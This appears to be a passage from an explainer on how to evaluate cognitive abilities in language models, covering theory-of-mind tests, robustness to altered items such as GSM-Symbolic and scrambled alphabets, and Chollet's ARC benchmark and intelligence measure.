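The 2024 result is strong evidence against the preference that the 2007 study reported. Infants might still be able to tell helping from hindering but not care which puppet they reach for. To test whether they can tell the difference, researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on preference.

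### Bringing the methods to AI

Mitchell thinks that this kind of exchange is essential to science and too rare in AI, where conferences tend to dismiss replications as "incremental". She proposes six principles for testing the cognitive abilities of machines, drawing on work with infants and animals:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling is showing terror.
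2. Be sceptical of every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other ways of producing the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test items, to see whether the success is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Separate performance from competence.
6. Analyse the types of errors and take negative results seriously. For example, a study of GPT-4 found more errors on tasks whose correct answer was an unlikely string of text than on equivalent tasks with a likelier answer, which is a trace of its training to predict words.

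She considers the second perhaps the most important, and says that AI researchers have largely ignored it.

Rane and colleagues make a similar list and apply it to transitive inference, the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". Psychologists have studied this ability in children, rats and wasps. In the draft, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, six comparisons that linked seven items in a chain, and then asked about every possible pair. When the items were animals in their true order of size, GPT-4o was right 97% of the time. But it could have already known the animals' sizes, without inferring anything. It still scored 92% with strings of random characters, which have no known sizes. When the animals were in reverse order, a model that relied only on its knowledge of animals would have got the answers wrong. GPT-4o scored 78%, so it was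 mostly using the comparisons in the prompt, though its knowledge seems to have interfered.

The researchers then tried a task designed for animals, with no statements about size. On each trial GPT-4o saw two words, chose one and learned whether it was correct. A was correct when paired with B, B when paired with C, and so on up to F and G. GPT-4o learned these pairs within three to five trials. The researchers then tested it on new pairs, such as B and F. They left out A and G because A had always been correct and G always wrong, so a model could choose between them by remembering which had been correct more often. B and F had each been correct in one pair and wrong in another. GPT-4o scored 40%, roughly chance.

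Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no generalisable ability to make transitive inferences. But the trials never stated that the words formed an order, so GPT-4o may have failed because it treated each pair as a separate fact. It scored 92% on random strings, which shows that it could usually draw the inference when the order was explicit. Telling the model that the words have a hidden ranking would help to separate the two explanations. GPT-4o is also an old model that was not trained to reason at length, so the result is weak evidence about newer models.

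Pigeons can pass transitive-inference tests in more than one way. A page on Drake University's *relational learning* research describes a 2015 experiment on pigeons with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. The damage impaired only the pigeons that were not relying on how often each item had earned a reward. The simpler explanation, that pigeons rely on reward history, was therefore true of only some birds, and anyone who had used Morgan's canon to conclude that it was true of all of them would have been wrong.

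### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. The term comes from a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Since 2023 researchers have asked the same about language models, and the dispute has followed much the same course as the one about helpers.

The standard test is the false-belief task. In one version, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. After she reads the label, what does she believe is in the bag? In another version, Sally leaves her sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. Where will Sally look for her sandwich? Children begin to answer such questions correctly at around age four.

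Sam's belief about the bag has to be false because otherwise someone with no idea of other minds could answer correctly by saying what was in it. When Sam believes the bag holds chocolate and it doesn't, naming the actual contents gives the wrong answer. The test therefore controls for one simpler explanation, but not for the possibility that a model learned how such stories end from hundreds of stories about misleading labels in its training text.

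Most of the early positive results used tasks like these. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews those results. In the best-known study, Michal Kosinski gave both versions of the task to 11 language models and compared their results with those of children in earlier studies. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tasks don't measure it.

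Tomer Ullman, one of the three reviewers, had responded in 2023 with small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so a solver that tracks what she sees should answer "popcorn", while one that has only learned how such stories usually go should still answer "chocolate". GPT-3.5, which had passed the original, answered "chocolate". In other versions, a trusted friend tells the character what is really in the container, or someone moves an object from one visible place to another.

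Ullman's argument assumed that people would find the altered stories easy, which nobody had checked until Strachan and colleagues did in a 2024 study. In that study, GPT-4 performed at or above human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, which supported Kosinski. People, like the models, did worse on the altered stories than on the originals, but the models still did significantly worse than people. Hu and colleagues remark that this result can be taken to show either that neither group is perfect or that people are better. The second reading matters more for Ullman's argument, but so does the size of the gap, because a failure that many people share is poor evidence that a model lacks theory of mind.

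### What would count as having it?

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement arises because "having" theory of mind can mean either giving the answers people give or reaching those answers by the same kind of computation. They compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table can give the same products as a person without multiplying anything. Positive results mostly concern the first meaning, while altered stories are meant to test the second, so both sets of findings can be correct.

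Hu and colleagues also criticise the tests themselves, including the kind that Ullman made famous. Some of the flaws raise scores. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. This is easy to control for with a second story in which the fork starts in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen. Another flaw is harder to remove. If a company trains a model on published stories that earlier versions failed, the model will pass them next time whether or not its method has changed. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing models that nobody can update after the test appears.

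Other flaws lower scores. A child watches puppets act out a story, but a model reads it, and readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. If a story about a transparent bag adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is inside, a reader may suspect that she has to rely on the label. One published item introduces its wrong label with the words "yet, confusingly", which hints that a character will be confused. Altered stories can also require things unrelated to beliefs, such as knowing what transparency implies.

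*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) attempts to test how GPT-4o predicts people's choices, not only whether its predictions are correct. In the experiment, a character chooses between a box and a basket, each of which may hold apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied what the character believed was in each container, which fruit the character wanted and what each choice would cost, and had GPT-4o predict the choice. They compared its predictions with a formal model of how people reason about such cases, and with versions of that model that each lacked one component. Each incomplete version predicts a different pattern of errors, so the comparison is more informative than a passing score. The conclusion in the title is about GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old.

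### Predicting a person and adapting to one

In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection, which applies whatever computation a model uses. They argue that the tests only measure whether a model can predict what someone will do, which they call literal theory of mind. We assume that a person who can predict a partner's behaviour will also act on the prediction, but this needs testing in language models. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to adapt to a partner functional theory of mind (a different use of "functional" from the one for meerkats).

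They measure it by regret, the payoff that a player loses compared with the best possible play against the same partner. Over T rounds, the average regret is

(1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

where rₜ is the player's payoff in round t and r*ₜ is the payoff under the best play. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the best response to a partner who always plays rock is to play paper every time. A player who chooses at random will average 0 instead of 1, so its regret is 1.

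The researchers had several models play 100 rounds against a partner who always made the same move. They also asked the models to predict the partner's moves, and calculated how much each model would have lost by acting on its predictions. The table includes a simple program that counts the partner's past moves.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
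|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

LLaMA-2 could predict its partner's next move but still played little better than chance. In a later experiment, the researchers gave the newer LLaMA-3 70B its partner's next move in advance. Its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the counting program, which had to infer the partner's habits.

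The small reasoning model in the last row shows the reverse pattern. It hardly lost a round that it could have won, but did badly when asked to predict the partner. Against a partner whose moves depended on its own previous ones, its regret in the same game rose to 0.91. So a model can be good at predicting its partner but bad at choosing its own moves, or the reverse, as Riemer and colleagues argue.

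The counting program also limits what the experiment can show about theory of mind in the usual sense. It beat LLaMA-2 and Mixtral on both measures, yet nobody would credit it with ideas about its partner's beliefs. Continuing a long run of "rock, rock, rock" is also close to what language models learn in training. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care about what a model can do for the people it works with, and their test suits that purpose well. To support a claim that models attribute beliefs, the test would need a partner that is harder to predict than one that keeps repeating the same move.

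### How reasoning models do

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave theory-of-mind tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, with Claude's reasoning switched on and then off. All of them solved every standard Sally-Anne story. Grok made the only error on stories in which one character has a belief about another's belief. On stories that involve lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffing, GPT-5 made no mistakes and the others made very few.

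The researchers then wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because the models might have seen the originals in training. In four of these, the character could see the object on entering the room, because it was in a transparent container or lay on something instead of in it. No model fully solved any of the four. GPT-5 got half credit for the two with transparent containers and none for the others. On the remaining ten, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without.

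In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu comes home. Claude's summary of its reasoning called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Claude seems to have matched the story to a familiar type. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the alterations are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, supports something close to their view. It describes a study in which many errors on Ullman's stories disappeared once the text spelled out what transparency implies. The models could then say what the character believed, so they had apparently missed the step from "transparent" to "she can see it". But the extra sentence also makes the story look less like the classic one, which would help a pattern-matching model too, so this control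 doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

The stories have weaknesses of their own. There are only two of each kind, and de Haan and colleagues report no human scores on them. Some people might also say that Adu will first turn to the chest, where he left the flower.

Stories in which the character's belief is true give a stronger sign of pattern matching. De Haan and colleagues reprint another group's 2025 results for a benchmark modelled on the Sally-Anne test.

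| Model | Character has a false belief | Character has a true belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

A system that assumed every character was mistaken would score 100% on false beliefs (first column) and 0% on true beliefs (second column). OpenAI's early reasoning models partly fit this pattern. With more reasoning, o3-mini got better at false beliefs but worse at true ones. By contrast, o1 improved on true beliefs when it reasoned for longer, but only from 37% to 49%. If tested on false beliefs alone, o1-preview would have looked perfect. These models are old, but any model's false-belief score still needs to be checked against its true-belief score.

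Games against an opponent that adapts are harder to pass by recognising a story. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 251 people in two such games. In the first, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, and a program played an employer who chose whether to inspect. The program adjusted to the player's expectations over 150 rounds. GPT-5 earned 0.53 points per round, which was not significantly different from the 0.55 that people earned. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, earned 0.37 and shirked in 95% of rounds.

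GPT-4.1 caught up with people when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own. They attribute the gain to better reasoning about the opponent, and GPT-4.1 did predict the employer better than chance. But DeepSeek's model and Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. At least part of their improvement must have come from something else. For example, DeepSeek's model had almost never changed its choice before it was asked to make predictions, and an employer who adapts can easily exploit that.

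The second game was rock-paper-scissors, which the models played with neutral letters in place of the usual words. The opponents ranged from a program that didn't model the player at all to one that took into account how the player might be predicting it. People did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better and beat the human average against every opponent. The comparison was not quite even, because people had three seconds to choose each move, whereas GPT-5 had the history of the game in writing and could reason before it answered.

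Sohail and colleagues also tested rival explanations by modeling each strategy mathematically, from simply repeating choices that had been rewarded to anticipating how the opponent would react, and checking which model best fitted the choices made. In both games, GPT-5's choices best fitted a strategy of reasoning about the opponent's reasoning, which counts against the idea that it merely learned which moves were rewarded. The fit was imperfect. In the first game, simulations of this strategy changed choice in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 did so in 53%. A strategy that the researchers did not model could still fit better.

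These results support the claim that GPT-5, released in August 2025, can keep track of what characters in ordinary stories believe and can adapt to a strategic opponent in a simple game at least as well as people under time pressure. They don't show that it uses a specific ability to think about minds. Psychologists test for such an ability with a control task that replaces the person with a photograph. Someone photographs a cup on a table, then moves the cup to a shelf, and the solver is asked where the cup is in the photograph. As in the Sally-Anne task, the solver must keep an outdated version of the scene separate from the current one, but there are no beliefs to think about. If a model handles both tasks in the same way, its success doesn't depend on anything special to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (November 2026) reaches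 a similar conclusion and attributes the success to a general way of detecting divergence. A general mechanism could still work well with people, much as reading faces did for Hans, but it might fail in different situations than a human understanding of belief would.

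## Do a model's abilities survive changes that should not matter?

When Ullman made the bag in the false-belief story transparent, the right answer changed. Researchers can also change an item without changing the ability it requires, for instance by rewording it, replacing names, numbers or symbols, or adding an irrelevant detail. A system that has the ability should do about as well on the altered items as on the originals, while one that relies on memory or a shortcut should do worse.

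A drop in a model's score is hard to interpret by itself, because the change may have made the item harder for anyone. Researchers therefore need to give both versions to people as well. The quantity to look at is

D = (Mₒ − Mₐ) − (Hₒ − Hₐ)

where M is the model's accuracy, H is people's accuracy, and the subscripts stand for original and altered items. If D is near zero, the change hurt the model about as much as it hurt people. If D is large and positive, the model lost something that people kept.

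*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports all four numbers for a puzzle called a digit matrix. Three rows of three digits follow a pattern, and the solver fills in the missing digit. If the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 _, the answer is 6. The gap is normally in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell made one altered set with the gap in a random position and another with symbols instead of digits.

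| | Original | Gap moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

For the symbols, D is 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 points, so GPT-4 handled them about as well as people did. For the moved gap, D is 33.3 + 5.6 = 38.9 points. GPT-4 could locate the gap, since it gave the right position in all nine cases when asked. A likely reason for the drop is that GPT-4 learned to continue text. When the gap comes last, the answer is the next thing to write, but when the gap comes earlier, GPT-4 also has to use what follows it. On the original items alone, GPT-4 would have looked better than people at these puzzles.

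D can miss a weakness when a model already fails most of the original items, because its score cannot fall much further.

### Paired items and repeated runs

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 original items right and 74 of the altered versions. The six-point drop could be chance. If the researcher has matched each altered item with its original, the individual changes help show how likely that is. Suppose the model lost 16 items it had solved before and gained ten it had missed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. But if the model lost six items and gained none, the probability under the same assumption would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Both cases produce the same totals, so a researcher who reports only totals leaves out the evidence that distinguishes them.

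In Lewis and Mitchell's test with stories, GPT-4 had to say which of two stories was more analogous to a third. It was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first and on 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% in either order. If order made no difference, GPT-4 would still lose five problems and gain none about 6% of the time, so this result alone is only weak evidence of a bias. But an earlier run by other researchers had given 16 right with the correct story first and 11 with it second, and two results in the same direction make a real bias towards the first story much more likely.

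Researchers also need to run each item several times, because many models answer the same question differently from one run to the next and may get an altered item wrong for reasons unrelated to the change. Any single rewrite may happen to be easier or harder than the original. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing several versions of each item, but they can't count the versions as independent, since 50 versions of one problem provide less information about a model than 50 different problems.

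### Letter strings in a strange alphabet

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings and digit matrices. GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on most types of letter-string problem. The researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3 without direct training on such problems.

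Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 was reciting its training data. In *Response* (2023), they changed the alphabet. A small change is enough to see how this works. Here e and m have swapped places:

a b c d m f g h i j k l e n o p q r s t u v w x y z

If abc changes to abd, how should ijkl change? In both alphabets d comes after c, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The answer is ijkm in the normal alphabet and ijke in the new one, where e comes after l. A solver who answers ijkm when using the new alphabet has probably fallen back on the familiar order.

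Hodel and West also tested people, mainly to check that the altered problems were valid. Lewis and Mitchell then ran a more systematic version with 263 people and three GPT models. They used 28 alphabets with between two and 20 letters moved, and others made entirely of symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while all three models did worse with the altered alphabets and worst with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4% and GPT-4 45.2%. The difference was smaller on harder problems, where people did badly too. On the hardest, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%, and neither score depended much on the alphabet.

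Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a strange alphabet adds a second task. The solver has to count to find each letter's place in the new order, and language models were known to count badly. The alphabet in their paper begins x y l k w b f z t, and its 13th to 18th letters are q a h v g m.

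In one reordered alphabet, v is the 16th letter, m the 18th, f the 7th and t the 9th. If qahv changes to qahm, the last letter moves two places, so kwbf should change to kwbt. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used the code to look up these positions and solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about as well as people. Without code it did significantly worse. With code, it did equally well on another alphabet that the researchers had just made up, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

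Lewis and Mitchell objected that solving such problems doesn't require numbering the letters, only understanding what "next" means in the new alphabet. They had checked that GPT-4 understood this. It always named the next letter correctly, and the previous one at least 97% of the time. This is a good answer for steps of one place, but steps of two do require a little counting.

In the experiment with code, writing out its reasoning could by itself have improved GPT-4's score. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it had no code, but with code it usually wrote out its reasoning as well. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have separated this effect from that of counting with code.

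The best current models have largely overcome the difficulty. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 problems each from Webb and colleagues' benchmark. Their paper, *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, does not describe any use of code.

| Model | Steps of one place | Steps of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
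| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had scored 51.5% on steps of two places in the earlier study. Long and colleagues didn't test the normal alphabet, so these figures don't show how much the strange alphabet lowered scores. But since no score can exceed 100%, it can have lowered GPT-5.4's score on steps of one place by at most 0.8 points. The problems have been public since 2023 and may have been in GPT-5.4's training data, which leaves some doubt about why it succeeded.

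The low scores may also mislead, because some reasonable answers may have been marked wrong. Long and colleagues accepted only the stored answer to each problem. Several models did worst when they had to repair a sequence that contained one wrong letter. With steps of two places, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of these problems and GLM-5.3 only 7%. If bfghi changes to efghi in the normal alphabet, the intended rule is to repair the sequence, but "replace the first letter with e" fits equally well. GPT-4 with code had missed all ten of Webb and colleagues' repair problems with steps of two places, but each of its answers followed a valid alternative rule.

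### Word problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the same logic to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 problems into templates. In one of the original problems, a child has 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls, and the solver has to find the number of balls (14). In the template, a program fills in the names and numbers at random, subject to conditions such as a whole-number answer. The team generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models.

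They also made two kinds of longer problem. In one kind, the extra clauses affect the answer. For example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. If the price also drops to $0.30 after 25 minutes and bills over $10 get a 25% discount, the same call costs $18. In the other kind, the extra clause is irrelevant. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

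| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying steps from their training data instead of reasoning. They wrote that a grade-school student who understood mathematics would not vary so much when only the names changed, but they didn't test any students, so D is unknown for every column. The relevant clauses also make a problem harder for anyone. If a solver gets each calculation right with probability q, its chance of getting n in a row right is about qⁿ, which falls as n rises even if the solver's reasoning is perfect.

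The effect of new names and numbers has held up least well. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov point out that a score on 100 original problems is uncertain. A score of 88%, for example, has a standard error of about 3.2 points. After allowing for this, they found no significant change for 21 of the 25 models, a drop for three and a rise for one. Two of those four changes are doubtful because, in the published results, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have exactly the same scores on the altered problems as their instruction-tuned versions, though their original scores differ. This looks like a copying error.

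Ivanova and colleagues had only total scores, so they couldn't pair the items and could easily have missed small drops. When they compared seven models from different families together, they found weak evidence of a decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact, and they accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, all small and open, and kept the result for every question. For each model they fitted an equation of the form

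log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bV + cγ + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original. The term u varies by template, to allow for some problems being hard in every version. γ measures the size of the numbers in a question as the sum of their logarithms, so a question with 10 and 100 gets 1 + 2 = 3 (before centring). Without the γ term, the alteration had a significant effect in eight of the 20 models.

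The altered problems also used larger numbers than the originals. In the toy problem, for example, the program picks a total between 100 and 500, while the original total was 62. After Długosz and colleagues accounted for number size, the alteration no longer had a significant effect on four of the eight models. For two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. The alteration therefore revealed different weaknesses in different models, and in most of the 20 the test detected none.

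### Irrelevant clauses and other changes

The drop from irrelevant clauses was much larger, and Ivanova and colleagues found it significant in every model. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the clauses were irrelevant. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released them, so the new study had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 others and GPT-5.5 judge whether each was irrelevant. GPT-5.5 accepted only 117. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total.

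With all 945 clauses, the study reproduced the original drop almost exactly. With the 117 clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, which was not distinguishable from no loss. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the study used the same version that was current in 2024. Since the model had not improved, the choice of clauses must have made its drop disappear.

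The filter may also have removed clauses that mislead models but would not mislead people. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, accepted 36% of the clauses, while the first judge accepted 12%, and the two often disagreed. The drop in accuracy was still close to zero with either judge's selection. Some of Apple's own items seem clear enough, since few people would subtract small kiwis from a count of kiwis. Testing people on all the clauses would show how many were ambiguous.

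*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. It used the same 100 problems and applied seven kinds of change at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the researchers added irrelevant material, and the stronger models mostly handled changes of wording and format.

Scores also drop when researchers distort the text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, which the researchers call an anomaly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, handled substituted words fairly well but did badly with distorted syntax and visual encodings, and some fell to zero. Claude had lost almost nothing to irrelevant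 clauses, so it may have had trouble decoding the text rather than doing the mathematics. People would probably find distorted text harder too, so these drops don't show how much of the difficulty is specific to models.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors cut GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90% to 70%, even though the model wrote out its working. A person reading the same garbled text might also misread some of it.

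Running code protects a model from some changes, but not all. It helped GPT-4 with strange alphabets, and it removed the effect of large numbers in Długosz and colleagues' experiment. But on GSM-Symbolic, *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) found that code was the least robust of the methods it compared. If a model misreads the problem, it writes the wrong program, and running that program correctly doesn't fix the mistake.

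### Likely and unlikely answers

A researcher can also keep the instructions the same and change only how familiar the correct answer looks. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this familiarity would affect the performance of a model trained to predict text, even on tasks where it should make no difference.

A cipher is a good test of whether a model's abilities survive irrelevant changes. If a cipher moves each letter one place along the alphabet, "cat" becomes "dbu". The solver decodes a message by moving each letter back one place, whether the result is an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher, and it decoded 51% of the messages correctly when they were likely sequences of words, but only 13% when they were unlikely. A solver that is unsure of a letter can guess it from the surrounding words,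 which helps with ordinary sentences and hurts with jumbles.

Lewis and Mitchell note that people also do better with familiar material, so a gap of this kind doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. But it does show that GPT-4 was not reliably applying the letter-by-letter rule. A high score on ordinary messages would therefore be a poor predictor of how well GPT-4 could decode a list of passwords.

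Training models to reason reduced this weakness but didn't remove it at first. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated four of the tasks with o1, OpenAI's first series of reasoning models. o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was likely text, and it wrote more before reaching an unlikely answer. Much like reaction time in psychology, the length of a model's working may show that one version of a task is harder even when the model gets both right. The effort setting also affects accuracy. On the strange alphabet with steps of one place, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% at low effort and 99.2% at high effort, so a drop measured at low effort may disappear at high effort.

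### When does a drop show a missing ability?

Among these cases, the moved gap in the digit matrices is the strongest evidence of a missing ability. People's scores did not fall, while GPT-4's fell by 33 points even though it could identify the gap. Its skill with the original matrices depended on the answer coming last. However, Lewis and Mitchell had asked for the answer "as briefly as possible", so the result only covers answers given without written working. GPT-4 might have solved more of the altered matrices if it had written out its steps.

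The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic, by contrast, made the arithmetic harder, and for several models the drop was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for that. When researchers suspect an extra demand like this, it's best to test it separately, as Lewis and Mitchell did when they asked for the next letter, or to remove it, as Webb and colleagues tried to do with code. If the drop disappears when only that demand is removed, the altered item was harder for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. If the drop remains, there is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

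When the scores fit both explanations, a model's errors can help distinguish them. In the alphabet with e and m swapped, a model that keeps answering ijkm is using the normal alphabet. One that answers ijkn or ijkf has more likely lost track of its position in the alphabet. The two models could have the same score, but only the first model's errors show that it depends on the familiar order.

If a model's score does not drop, that shows only that the model can handle the kind of change the researcher made. GPT-5.4's results are good evidence that it can apply six simple rules in one scrambled alphabet. Long and colleagues warn against treating these results as evidence of general reasoning ability, because they did not test other alphabets or combinations of rules.

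## Can a model learn a new kind of problem from a few examples?

GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the letter-string problems it was given in a scrambled alphabet, but it may have been trained on published ones. François Chollet argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a test of intelligence must distinguish the effects of such training from the ability to work out a new rule.

According to Chollet, a developer can give a program skill at any single task by supplying so much training data that few situations remain new, or by building in knowledge, as programmers did when they wrote their own understanding of chess into chess programs. Either way, the skill reflects what the developer supplied, and the program may be useless at any other game. A person has to learn chess using abilities that also apply to other tasks, so skill at chess is better evidence of intelligence in a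 person than in a program. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of experience it needed.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In simplified form, his measure is

I = average over tasks of w × G / (P + E)

where only tasks on which the system reaches a set level of skill add to the total, and

- w is the value that the tester places on that skill.
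- G, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the simplest account of the training examples leaves out. If that account already solves the test, G is zero.
- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained before it started.
- E, for experience, is the amount of useful information that the system receives while learning. If it fails to absorb something and has to see it again, that information counts again.

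The full version also averages over the training sequences a system might get. Suppose two systems both master a task with w = 1, G = 0.5 and P = 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.3, it scores 0.5/0.5 = 1 on this task. If the second needs 4.8, it scores 0.5/5 = 0.1.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real systems, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that length. The formula is more useful as a guide for designing tests.

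### A puzzle in coloured squares

Chollet published his grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), with the paper. The grids have up to 30 cells on a side and up to ten colours, and each task is meant to have its own rule. The tasks require basic concepts that developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects hold together and that one shape can lie inside another.

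Here is a small task in the same style. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the black background.

```
              Input       Output

Example 1     2 2 0 0     2 2 0 0
              2 0 0 0     2 0 0 0
              0 0 0 3     0 0 0 2

Example 2     0 4 0 0     0 1 0 0
              0 0 0 1     0 0 0 1
              0 0 1 1     0 0 1 1

Test          6 0 0 0     ?
              6 6 0 0
              0 0 0 5
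```

The rule "change 3 to 2 and 4 to 1" fits both examples but leaves the test grid unchanged. The intended rule is that the small object takes the colour of the large one, so the 5 becomes a 6. The first rule may well be simpler for a system with no concept of an object, and this is what makes generalising difficult.

A third rule, that every object takes the colour with the lower number, also fits. It would turn the large shape in the test into 5s. Someone looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of this rule, since the squares show no numbers, but a language model often receives the grids as digits. A solver can also reach the correct grid by a rule the designer never intended, and researchers use a related set of puzzles, ConceptARC, to investigate this.

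### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The winner of the first public contest on ARC-AGI-1, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Early language models did worse. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o in four years.

Scores jumped with the arrival of reasoning models. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet, who had doubted language models' ability to adapt, said o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

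By then Chollet had co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks have the same format but combine several rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people spend about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 on an older one.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% | |
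| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% | |
| December 2024 | o3, high computing | 87.5% | |
| 2025 | Contest winner | | 24.0% |
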